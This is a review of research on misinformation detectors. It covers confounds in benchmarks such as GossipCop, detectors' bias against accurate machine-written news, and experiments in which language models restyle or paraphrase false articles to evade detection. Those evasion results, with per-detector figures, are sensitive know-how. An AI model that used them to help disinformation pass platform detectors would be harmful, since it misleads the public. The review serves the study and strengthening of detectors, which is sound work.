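# Do misinformation detectors learn machine writing style instead of falsehood?

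## What a misinformation detector is and what it learns from

A misinformation detector is a computer program that labels a text true or false. Serious research on such programs began after the 2016 US presidential election, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Many papers use the term "fake news detection" for much the same task.

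A text-based detector has only the words of an article, so it has to infer veracity (whether the article's claims are true) from the way the article reads. This became harder once writers of all kinds took up large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reputable news agencies use them to draft or improve accurate reports (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*), and malicious writers use them to fabricate stories. The wording of an article can therefore carry traces of both its veracity and its authorship (whether a person or a language model wrote it). A detector may respond to either, and its accuracy alone does not show which.

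### Training a detector

A misinformation detector is trained on articles already labelled true or false. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, write each item as a pair (x, y), where x is the article and y is 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The detector is built on a pretrained language model, usually BERT, RoBERTa or a related model. These neural networks are small by present standards, and their earlier training on general text enables them to turn a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its vocabulary, grammar and subject. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, feed in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass the resulting vector to one small extra layer, which outputs a score for "real" and a score for "fake". A standard formula converts the two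 scores into p, the estimated probability that the article is false.

At the start p is close to useless, and fine-tuning improves it. For each training article the computer works out the cross-entropy loss,

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p agrees with the label and large when it does not. Take an article with the label "false", so that y = 1. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3. The computer adjusts the weights of the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next few articles, and carries on. Wu and colleagues go through the training set five times in this way, Su, Zhuo and colleagues ten times.

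After that, the weights stay fixed, and the detector labels an article "false" if p is above a threshold, such as 0.5. An operator who wants to flag fewer accurate articles can raise the threshold to 0.8, but the detector will then miss more false ones. A single threshold cannot correct scores that are too high for one kind of writer and about right for another.

Facts enter this procedure only through the label. The loss does not distinguish between a cue related to truth and one that merely accompanies it in the training data. Text does contain cues that a detector can use. *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, compared word counts in trusted news copy with those in articles from satire, hoax and propaganda sites. The unreliable articles used "you" and related words nearly seven times as often, superlatives about 1.2 times as often, and numbers less than half as often.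 But these are habits of writers and editors that a careful liar can drop.

### Other tools for related jobs

Srba and colleagues sort automatic detection methods into four families, by whether they examine the style of a text, its spread through a network, the reputation of its source, or its agreement with reliable references. A method based on spread might look at the accounts that share a story. In *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) ran a bot-detection program over a sample of Twitter users who had posted political news. The program classed almost 22% of the users involved with false stories as bots, compared with about 9% of those involved with true ones. Signals like this exist only after people have begun to share a story.

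Evidence-based checking compares the claims in a text with retrieved sources, so it can settle cases that the wording alone cannot. Such cases are common. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight expert annotators reviewed samples of short claims from 29 datasets, and all eight judged that at least half the claims could not be validly assessed without searching for evidence. Some claims were too vague to assess even with a search, such as a claim about "the senator" that doesn't say which senator. Longer texts could be assessed more often because they give more context. When a text doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is true, but a text-only detector still scores well, there is a serious risk that the detector is relying on something other than truth.

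An authorship detector, as in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), is meant to tell a language model's text from a person's. A correct answer does not show whether the text is true. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had human readers judge authorship and truthfulness separately. The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments of news texts, using one scale from human to machine and another from legitimate to fake. They could not reliably distinguish machine-written from human-written text.

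Research on detectors has often treated the two questions as one. Su, Cardie and Nakov give the example of a 2019 study of Grover, a model that generates news articles. The study described its task as detecting "neural fake news", but its classifier in effect separated Grover's articles from human-written ones. They grant that equating machine-written with false was arguably reasonable when few honest writers used such models.

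### Where the labels come from

A detector gets information about facts only through its labels, so what it learns depends heavily on who assigned them and to what. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) explains that fact-checkers can rate a single claim, a whole article, or a publisher's general record. Publisher ratings are by far the easiest to obtain at scale, because one rating covers everything the outlet publishes. But they make the labels noisy, because unreliable publishers also print accurate articles, which the dataset then marks as false.

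Two of the benchmarks researchers use most are part of FakeNewsNet, which Shu and colleagues released in 2018. Its PolitiFact part covers US politics and contains 432 false and 624 true articles. Journalists and experts at the fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied the verdicts. Shu and colleagues collected the news articles behind them, using web archives and Google searches when the original page was gone. Verhoeven and colleagues note that each verdict is about a claim, but the dataset applies it to the entire article.

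The GossipCop part covers celebrity news and is much larger, with 5,323 false and 16,817 true articles. GossipCop, another fact-checking site, scored entertainment stories from 0 to 10, and those below 5 became the false class. Almost 90% of its stories scored below 5, so Shu and colleagues took their true articles from the entertainment site E! Online instead, and counted everything on it as true without rating each article. The false articles come from some 200 publishers, while the true ones share a single house style.

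Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested the FakeNewsNet dataset with a deliberately simple model that only weighs the individual words in a headline. It reached about 78% accuracy, compared with 81% for BERT using the full article. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" in the simple model were mostly celebrity names, including "brad" and "pitt".

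In the third benchmark, Labeled Unreliable News by Rashkin and colleagues, every article is labeled according to its publisher. The articles labeled true come from the Gigaword news archive. Those labeled false come from seven websites, including The Onion (satire), American News (hoaxes) and Natural News (propaganda), so a sober, accurate report published by Natural News would count as false.

Experimenters usually cut these collections down to equal numbers of true and false articles. Wu and colleagues use versions with 450 articles for PolitiFact, 7,916 for GossipCop and 7,500 for Labeled Unreliable News. They hold back a fifth for testing. For PolitiFact that is only 90 articles, so a single article changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point, and small differences between detectors mean very little.

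### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the label means. A shortcut is a rule that a classifier learns from a confound, and it works only on data with the same correlation.

Zhou and colleagues give a clear example in which the confound is the website an article came from. They used NELA, another news collection with publisher-level labels. When training and test articles came from the same sites, RoBERTa reached 96.9% accuracy. When the test sites were new to it, accuracy averaged 80.4% over five runs, with the best run above 90% and the worst below 60%. They then shuffled the labels among the sites at random, so that the labels no longer indicated reliability, and trained again on articles from the same sites. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, which it can only have done by recognising the sites. A detector can therefore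 score in the mid-nineties from site identity alone, though this does not prove that a detector trained on the real labels relies only on that.

Authorship can act as a cue in the same way as the website. If most of the false articles in a training set come from a language model and most of the true ones from people, then signs of machine writing predict "false" within that set. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related cue, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's wording is according to a language model and is often used to identify machine-written text. The study split existing benchmarks so that high perplexity went with one label in training and the opposite label in testing. On GossipCop, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell to 25.6%, compared with 79.1% after training on a random sample of the same size. On PolitiFact it fell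 from 97.1% to 77.1%. The 25.6% score suggests that the detector had learned the cue and was applying it to articles where it pointed to the wrong label. Because the study created this reversal deliberately, the figures show how readily a detector learns the cue, but not how strong the cue is in the benchmarks as published.

### Four classes of text

To test whether a detector responds to a text's authorship or its truth, an experimenter must vary the two separately, using true and false texts from both human and machine writers. The table shows an invented news item for each of the four combinations.

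| Class | Invented example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written true | "No swimming till spring. Councillors voted 6 to 3 last night to shut the Harlow Bay pool for eight months and fix that roof." | True |
| Human-written false | "They're selling our pool!! Councillors voted 6 to 3 last night to shut it FOR GOOD and you weren't even asked." | False |
| Machine-written true | "The Harlow Bay council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close the municipal pool for eight months, allowing essential roof repairs to proceed." | True |
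| Machine-written false | "The Harlow Bay council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close the municipal pool permanently, allowing a sale of the site to proceed." | False |

The two human-written versions differ in tone as well as content, so a detector could separate them without using any information about what the council decided. The machine-written versions differ in little except the decision. Real articles don't divide this neatly, and many human-written falsehoods are sober in tone. A crossed dataset contains all four classes, in proportions that make authorship useless for predicting whether an article is true.

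Results on such data need to be read by per-class accuracy, the share of texts in each class that the detector labels correctly. Suppose a test set has 400 human-written true articles, 400 human-written false, 100 machine-written true and 100 machine-written false. A detector labels 380, 360, 10 and 99 of them correctly, in that order. Its overall accuracy is about 85% (849 out of 1,000), but it labels 90 of the 100 machine-written true articles as false.

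Published results have the same problem. Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained ALBERT-large, another relative of BERT, on GossipCop++, an extension of GossipCop with machine-written false articles. The model's overall accuracy was 85.2%. It correctly classified 93.0% of the human-written true articles and 98.5% of the machine-written false ones, but only 56.4% of the human-written false ones, which is not much better than guessing. The test contained no machine-written true articles, so the overall accuracy could not include mistakes on them. Su, Cardie and Nakov included all four classes and made per-class accuracy their main measure.

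A detector can make two kinds of error with machine-written text. It can flag a true article as false because the prose reads like a language model's, which harms, for instance, a reporter who used a model to tidy up an accurate article. It can also pass a false article as true because a model wrote it in the even tone of a news agency, without the capitals and exclamation marks that made the human version easy to detect. The same detector can make both errors on different articles.

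## The view that detectors treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood

According to this view, a detector whose machine-written training examples are mostly false will also flag accurate machine-written text as false. Most of the evidence comes from the 2023 paper by Su, Zhuo and colleagues on bias against text from language models. Researchers had already deliberately built the link between machine authorship and falsehood into a detector in 2019.

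### Grover and "neural fake news"

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used the term "neural fake news" for propaganda that a neural network writes in the style of real news. They worried that propagandists would soon produce convincing articles in bulk. To study the threat, they built Grover, which writes an article to fit a given headline, date and website. Human raters gave human-written propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's versions of the same stories 2.42.

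The Grover detection experiment used the labels "Human" and "Machine", not true and false. The classifiers trained on 5,000 articles written by people and 5,000 that Grover generated from the headlines and other details of ordinary news stories. A version of Grover was the most accurate classifier, at 92%, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

Grover's articles were detectable partly because of how it chose words. At each step it drew only from the most probable candidates, which together made up, for example, 96% of the total probability. People sometimes use improbable words. If each word of a human text has a 0.96 chance of falling within the top 96%, the chance that all n words do so is 0.96ⁿ, which is about 1.7% for 100 words and roughly one in 700 million for 500. A long article with no improbable words is therefore almost certainly machine-written, whether it is true or false.

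Zellers and colleagues noted that machines can write truthful news and that their classifiers relied on patterns of wording more than on evidence. They wanted humans to stay involved because the classifiers could flag real news. Even so, they recommended that platforms scan news articles with models like Grover, and expected the results to help moderators find likely disinformation.

An objection came within months, in October 2019, when MIT News' *Better fact-checking for fake news* described an experiment by Tal Schuster, Regina Barzilay and colleagues. They had a language model extend an article about NASA scientists and solar eruptions. The added passage, on how the new data would help research into the Earth's magnetic fields, was informative and fully correct, but a detector of machine text still labeled it fake. Schuster argued that the defining feature of fake news is "factual falseness",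 regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. This objection has become more pressing as honest uses of language models have multiplied. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of social media messages during disasters, gives the example of a genuine victim who uses a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A platform that rejects machine-written messages could lose that person's report.

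These objections concern misused authorship detectors. It is less obvious that a misinformation detector, which learns from examples labeled true or false, would also treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood.

### How GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ were made

Su, Zhuo and colleagues tested this by adding machine-written articles to the GossipCop and PolitiFact parts of FakeNewsNet. They first dropped any article without a title or a description. To make each false article, they gave ChatGPT the title and description of a human-written false article and told it to fabricate an article from them. One prompt claimed that Kim Kardashian and Kanye West were installing a panic room after a robbery in Paris, and ChatGPT's article added a home spa.

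The prompt also asked for the title and body in a fixed format, so that a program could extract them and discard the rest. Simpler prompts tend to leave recurring layouts or labels in the text, which would make detection trivial. Su, Zhuo and colleagues tested the method with MAUVE, which measures how closely one collection of texts resembles another. Articles generated by simply asking for a fake news story scored 3.1% against PolitiFact's human-written false articles and 1.2% against GossipCop's. With the new prompt, the scores rose to 72.5% and 71.8%. The new prompt still leaves differences that a classifier could learn.

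ChatGPT produced the machine-written true class by paraphrasing true articles, so its instructions differed from those for the false articles. The finished datasets had these sizes, according to the follow-up by Su, Cardie and Nakov.

| Dataset | Human-written true | Human-written false | Machine-written true | Machine-written false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 8,168 | 4,084 | 4,169 | 4,084 |
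| PolitiFact++ | 194 | 97 | 132 | 97 |

The test of bias depends on the paraphrases being true. Su, Zhuo and colleagues filtered them by hand, and two of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases from each dataset. They rated the two versions about equally for readability, credibility and news style. A program that measures similarity of meaning gave an average score of 0.95 out of 1. None of these measures checks each claim, and a paraphrase that gets one figure wrong can still score highly for similarity.

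Such errors do happen. In *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite about 10,000 short news items, and reviewers found small discrepancies, mostly added context, in 9% of a sample. A similar error rate in GossipCop++ would matter for a close result, but it could not explain Su, Zhuo and colleagues' results.

### Accuracy on the four classes

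They fine-tuned five families of pretrained model (RoBERTa, BERT, ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa), each in a large and a base size. The training data came from GossipCop++ and contained human-written true, human-written false and machine-written false articles in the ratio 2:1:1, but no machine-written true articles.

In that mix, every machine-written article is false, and two-thirds of the human-written ones are true. A rule that ignored content and labeled all machine text false and all human text true would be right 75% of the time. It would mislabel every true machine-written article, but the training data contains none, so training would not correct the error.

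The table gives each detector's per-class accuracy on GossipCop++, in percent.

| Detector | Human-written true | Human-written false | Machine-written false | Machine-written true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.6 | 69.7 | 99.8 | 31.2 |
| BERT-large | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 |
| BERT-base | 87.5 | 66.6 | 99.3 | 46.0 |
| ELECTRA-large | 80.2 | 71.7 | 99.9 | 32.0 |
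| ELECTRA-base | 86.1 | 63.5 | 99.6 | 33.5 |
| ALBERT-large | 93.0 | 56.4 | 98.5 | 58.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 85.7 | 59.2 | 97.9 | 49.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 |
| DeBERTa-base | 93.0 | 57.4 | 98.4 | 41.5 |

RoBERTa-large was the best of the ten detectors at finding human-written falsehoods, and it missed only one of the 817 machine-written false articles. But it also labeled about three-quarters of the machine-written true articles false. The other detectors did better on those articles, but the best, ALBERT-large, got only 58.0% of them right. Each detector was at least 34 percentage points less accurate on machine-written true articles than on human-written true ones. The machine-written ones were paraphrases of true news from the same source, so a difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap.

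The detectors responded to more than authorship, however. A detector that relied only on authorship would flag true and false machine-written articles equally often, but ALBERT-large flagged 98.5% of the false ones and 42.0% of the true ones. Su, Cardie and Nakov found the same pattern in their follow-up and suggest that such detectors still learn some features that predict whether machine-written text is factual. The difference in flagging rates could also come from the separate prompts used to generate the true and false articles, in which case it would have little to do with truth.

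The political news in PolitiFact++ tested the detectors on unfamiliar material. Accuracy on machine-written true articles was again low, from 25.8% to 59.8%, but not always because a machine wrote them. RoBERTa-large got 25.8% of the machine-written true articles right and only 30.4% of the human-written ones, so it was labeling most political news false, whoever wrote it. DeBERTa-base gives clearer evidence of a bias against machine text, with 39.2% accuracy on machine-written true articles and 90.2% on human-written ones. Some classes had only 97 articles, so small differences between detectors are not reliable.

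### Which features of style differ

Su, Zhuo and colleagues used stylometry, the study of measurable features of style, to find out what the detectors might be responding to. They used the NELA (News Landscape) features, which a software toolkit computes from a news text. These cover style, complexity, bias, emotional tone, moral language and references to events. For each feature, the researchers compared the averages for human-written true, human-written false and machine-written false articles, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

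On GossipCop++, most of the features separated machine-written false articles from human-written false ones. They included:

- quotation marks, exclamation marks and words in capitals
- proper nouns, pronouns and common function words
- article length, word length and readability scores
- hedging words, opinion words and the number of dates

Far fewer features separated human-written true articles from human-written false ones. A classifier that relies on style can therefore learn machine authorship more easily than falsehood. The follow-up found a similar pattern in length alone. In GossipCop++, true and false articles by people had a similar spread of lengths, while machine-written articles, especially the false ones, clustered in a narrower range.

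Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, on the NELA features. They then trained a second version using only the features that did not differ significantly between human-written and machine-written false articles. For example, they kept modal verbs (such as "could" and "might") and reporting verbs but excluded quotation marks and hedging words.

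| Accuracy on GossipCop++ (%) | All NELA features | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written true | 77.1 | 71.5 |
| Human-written false | 47.3 | 53.9 |
| Machine-written false | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| Overall | 74.3 | 70.9 |

With all the features, the model caught nearly every machine-written false article but fewer than half of the human-written ones. With the reduced set, this gap narrowed from 48 percentage points to 33. The gap also narrowed, though by less, for a decision tree, another simple type of model. Its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.7% on machine-written false articles and rose from 54.8% to 57.9% on human-written ones.

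Su, Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the first models had relied on features particular to machine text. The fall in accuracy on machine-written false articles supports that reading. The rise on human-written false articles is weaker evidence, because accuracy on human-written true articles fell by nearly as much. Average accuracy over the two human-written classes barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.7%, so the reduced model mostly labeled more human text false without getting much better at telling which of it was false.

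The regressions also can't show what happens inside RoBERTa or BERT, which work from the full text rather than a list of counts. Su, Zhuo and colleagues describe the stylistic shortcuts as a plausible explanation that may not account for everything a detector does. The published regression results leave out machine-written true articles, the class that matters most here.

A different kind of experiment, by Wan and colleagues, makes the mechanism more believable. They tied the emotional tone of articles to their veracity labels in the training data. As training continued, the detectors became less accurate on the test articles, but their accuracy at classifying sentiment, which they were not being trained to do, rose by up to 26.7%. Detectors can evidently learn to recognize a feature of style from veracity labels alone, if the two are correlated in the training data.

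### The limit set by the training data

The detectors in the 2023 study were trained on thousands of machine-written false articles and no machine-written true ones, so they learned to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood. This doesn't show that detectors built before language models came into wide use share the bias, since their training data contained hardly any machine text. It also doesn't show that a detector will rely on authorship rather than veracity when authorship doesn't help predict the label. Su, Zhuo and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data and model architectures they used, and say that other configurations might give different results. When they added accurate machine-written articles to the training data, most of the bias disappeared.

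The follow-up experiments also suggest that the problem comes from the training data. When half of the false training articles were machine-written and all of the true ones human-written, RoBERTa-large scored 19.5% on machine-written true articles, close to the 24.2% in the original study. After training on only human-written articles, it scored 79.9%. The 19.5% score is evidence that the original result was not a fluke of one training run, but it is not an independent replication, because the two papers share authors, source articles and a text generator.

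How much the bias matters in practice depends on whether real training sets are lopsided in the same way, and there is some reason to expect that they are. Su, Zhuo and colleagues cite an estimate by Hanley and Durumeric that between January 2022 and April 2023 the output of machine-written articles grew by 79.4% on mainstream news sites and by 342% on misinformation sites. A training set drawn from both kinds of site and labeled by publisher might well have more machine text in the false class. But growth rates don't measure how much machine text each kind of site had to begin with. Mainstream sites were also publishing more of it, so the training set would contain at least some accurate machine-written articles, unlike the training data in the experiment.

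### Tests with newer models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replication with newer models, in which detectors are trained on the same three classes and then tested on accurate machine-written news. Several recent datasets could not support such a study. Sabri et al. (2025) sort news into real, human-written fake and machine-written fake, with no separate class for machine-written true text. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, built a benchmark of 6,798 machine-written articles, all classed as false. Many of the articles mix accurate statements with false ones, which makes the benchmark a demanding test of whether detectors catch subtle falsehoods, but a program that flagged all machine text would get a perfect score.

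Two studies from 2025 used machine-written versions of both true and false text. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* tested detectors on paraphrases by three language models. Detectors built on BERT, Llama and T5 performed well on a COVID-19 dataset, but no type of detector was consistently best on LIAR, a collection of short political claims. The results mainly measure how well detectors find false text after paraphrasing, so they give little evidence of how often detectors wrongly flag accurate text.

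The Urdu study by Ali and colleagues comes closer. They had GPT-4o rewrite both the true and the false items in four existing datasets using the same five prompts, which removes one weakness of GossipCop++. They then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to sort items into all four classes. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many items of a class the detector finds with how often it is right when it names that class. With the four datasets combined, machine-written true text had the lowest F1, at 0.74, against 0.77 for human-written true text and 0.89 for human-written false text. On some of the individual datasets, another class was hardest.

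That gap of 0.03 between the two true classes is not comparable to the gaps of 34 points and more on GossipCop++. This detector had accurate machine-written text in its training data. It also had to identify whether a human or a machine wrote each item, as well as whether the item was true, so it was scored as wrong when it labelled a true machine-written item as true and human-written.

The detector could also have used length as a cue. In the dataset of short headlines, false items were about three times as long as true ones, whether people or machines wrote them. Ali and colleagues trained one model to judge authorship and another to judge veracity on those headlines, then tested both on full-length articles. The authorship model still recognised machine text fairly well, but the veracity model labelled almost everything false, which Ali and colleagues attributed to the articles' length.

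## The view that machine rewriting lets falsehood through

The detectors trained on GossipCop++ often flagged accurate articles that a machine had written. Detectors can also miss a false article if a language model has rewritten it and removed the cues that showed it was false. Wei and colleagues say that people misuse language models in this way, keeping an article's deceptive meaning while changing its style, sentiment and signs of credibility.

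Researchers have tested this view with two kinds of rewriting. Restyling puts a text in another tone or in a publisher's style, while laundering paraphrases a false text without changing its claims. An experiment supports the view only if the detector misses more false articles after the rewrite and the rewritten articles are still false. Few published experiments establish both.

### Restyling on three benchmarks

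In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 restyle the test articles of three benchmarks, PolitiFact, GossipCop and Labeled Unreliable News. GPT-3.5 rewrote false articles in the style of CNN and true articles in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. Wu and colleagues tested 13 detectors. Ten had been trained on the benchmarks' own training articles, and the other three were zero-shot judges, language models that label an article true or false without training on labeled examples.

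The table shows macro-F1 scores, in percent, for six of the detectors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for true articles and the F1 for false ones. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Labeled Unreliable News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| DeBERTa | 86.3 → 74.6 | 73.8 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 53.3 |
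| SAFE (a smaller, purpose-built network) | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (zero-shot) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B (zero-shot) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

All 13 detectors performed worse on all three benchmarks. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 38%, comes from one zero-shot judge, LLaMA2-13B, which lost 38 points on Labeled Unreliable News. The largest loss among the ten trained detectors was 32 points.

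The losses probably differ because style predicts the label better in some benchmarks than in others. It predicts the label very well in Labeled Unreliable News, where the true articles come from a news archive and the false ones are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Restyling reverses this relationship by making the true articles read like a tabloid and the false ones like CNN. Wu and colleagues give much the same explanation. They add that the test articles come from publishers the detectors never saw in training, but this seems to conflict with their description of the split as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets.

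Restyling has less to reverse in GossipCop, since all of it is celebrity news. Celebrity names were strong cues in Zhou and colleagues' headline test, and a rewrite that keeps the story also keeps the names. This may partly explain why RoBERTa lost only 3 points on GossipCop, though Wu and colleagues did not test this. If so, the small loss is not evidence that the detector was using facts, since it would be relying on names, a shortcut that restyling does not remove. PolitiFact falls between the two, but its test set is so small that RoBERTa's 11-point loss amounts to about ten articles.

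### Which articles the detectors got wrong

Because Wu and colleagues restyled true and false articles at once, the overall scores do not show which error grew. Suppose a detector labels 82 of 100 true articles and 82 of 100 false ones correctly. After restyling, it might still get 82 true articles right but only 23 false ones, or 23 true ones and 82 false ones. Its accuracy is 52.5% either way, but it lets more falsehood through only in the first case. For this reason, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), who ran other models on the same restyled articles in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, left open which error grew.

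There is a clue in three further test sets, in which Wu and colleagues swapped the National Enquirer for The Sun, CNN for The New York Times, or both. These are RoBERTa's scores on Labeled Unreliable News:

| Style of the true articles | False articles as CNN | False articles as The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| National Enquirer | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| The Sun | 68.3 | 69.5 |

Changing the outlet for the false articles made a difference of about one point. Changing it for the true articles made a difference of 16 points, even though the false articles stayed the same. So about half of the 30-point loss in the main test came from true articles that RoBERTa flagged because they read like the National Enquirer. The result is often cited as proof that detectors miss false articles rewritten in a reputable style, but on this benchmark it reflects false alarms on true articles at least as much.

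In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) measured the two errors separately. They rewrote the 792 true and 792 false articles of a GossipCop test set in positive, negative and neutral tones, and had LLaMA-3.1-8B label every version zero-shot. They then counted how many labels changed in each class. Those counts give the following per-class accuracy, in percent.

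| Version of the articles | True articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 33.7 |
| Positive | 49.4 | 55.3 |
| Negative | 45.6 | 63.8 |
| Neutral | 79.5 | 25.4 |

The neutral rewrite had the effect that the view predicts. Accuracy on true articles hardly changed, while accuracy on false ones fell by 8 points. Of the 267 false articles that the model had caught in their original wording, 128 now passed as true, while 62 that it had missed were now flagged. On PolitiFact, the model caught 22 of 45 false articles before the neutral rewrite and 16 after it. Emotional rewriting, whether positive or negative, had the opposite effect and led the model to flag far more articles, both true and false. The model was already weak before any rewriting, when it missed two-thirds of GossipCop's false articles.

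Detectors trained on GossipCop reacted differently to the same neutral articles. DeBERTa classified 86.9% of the false articles correctly but only 55.3% of the true ones. SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues had trained on restyled articles to make it ignore style, classified 96.5% of the false articles correctly but only 7.3% of the true ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't give per-class results for these two detectors on the original articles, but SheepDog's macro-F1 fell from 77.1 to 39.6, so most of its errors on true articles must be new. A neutral machine rewrite made one detector miss false articles and another flag nearly everything as false, so the rewrite alone does not determine which error a detector makes.

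### Paraphrasing with no style to imitate

Laundering can be done by paraphrasing alone, without imitating a news outlet. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Rupak Kumar Das and Jonathan Dodge tested 17 detectors, from simple word-counting models to BERT, T5 and Llama, on text paraphrased by GPT, Llama and an older model called Pegasus. One dataset had 5,524 true and 5,030 false items about COVID-19. The other was LIAR, which has roughly 12,800 statements with six labels, from "true" to "pants-fire". The table gives F1 scores for four of the detectors.

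| Dataset and detector | Human-written | GPT paraphrase | Llama paraphrase | Pegasus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| COVID-19, T5 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.868 |
| COVID-19, Llama | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| COVID-19, LSTM (an older neural network) | 0.924 | 0.906 | 0.895 | 0.868 |
| LIAR, BERT | 0.232 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.238 |
| LIAR, T5 | 0.236 | 0.241 | 0.262 | 0.270 |
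| LIAR, Llama | 0.201 | 0.236 | 0.194 | 0.154 |
| LIAR, LSTM | 0.258 | 0.229 | 0.247 | 0.192 |

On the COVID-19 items, every detector did worse on every kind of paraphrase, but mostly by a few points, far less than on Labeled Unreliable News. On LIAR, some scores rose and others fell. These changes mean little because the detectors hardly worked even on the original statements. Their accuracy on those ranged from 18% to 27%, and always answering "half true", the most common label, would have scored about 21%. Das and Dodge conclude that detectors struggle more with paraphrased false news. However, they paraphrased the true items too, so their scores are ambiguous in the same way as those of Wu and colleagues.

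To find out why paraphrasing caused errors, Das and Dodge used LIME, a tool that explains individual classifier decisions. LIME makes many copies of the text with different words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, which gives each word a weight for how far it pushed the decision towards either label.

In the main example, BERT correctly labeled a human-written COVID-19 item false, and LIME gave high weights to words such as "hoax" and "misinformation". Llama's paraphrase used friendlier phrases, including "essential tip", and BERT labeled it true. A sentiment program's negative score fell from 0.58 for the original to 0.08 for the paraphrase, while its positive score rose from 0.01 to 0.21. In a second example, from the LIAR dataset, a GPT paraphrase introduced the vague phrase "not known to", and the LSTM wrongly labeled the statement false.

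Das and Dodge suggest that a shift in sentiment may explain the failures. They measured it across the COVID-19 dataset as

S = (P_h − N_h) − (P_l − N_l),

where P and N are the positive and negative scores, h stands for the human-written version and l for the language model's. The main example works out at (0.01 − 0.58) − (0.21 − 0.08) = −0.70, where the minus sign means that the paraphrase is more positive. About 6.9% of the GPT paraphrases shifted by more than 0.5 in one direction or the other. That is enough to account for BERT's loss of 0.008 on GPT paraphrases, but Das and Dodge did not check whether the items with shifted sentiment were the ones that BERT got wrong. The results of Tahmasebi and colleagues make the explanation more plausible, since they changed the tone deliberately and the labels changed with it.

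### The 2026 comparison of three language models

Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, avoided the ambiguity by rewriting only false articles. He took 1,000 from ISOT, a collection of news from 2016 and 2017, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite them once. He tested four detectors trained only on human-written articles. The test used the 906 false articles that had an acceptable rewrite from all three models, and 906 unaltered true articles. The scores are F1 on the false class.

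| Detector | Original | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Support vector machine on word frequencies | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

Because the true articles never changed, any fall in these scores comes from detectors missing more false articles. DeBERTa's score of 0.738 implies that it caught about 59% of Claude's versions and let roughly 370 of the 906 through. The support vector machine, a much simpler program, still caught close to nine in ten in its worst case, so using a larger detector gave no protection in this test. The model that fooled the detector most often also varied by detector, so a platform that tested its detector against only one model could miss the worst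 case.

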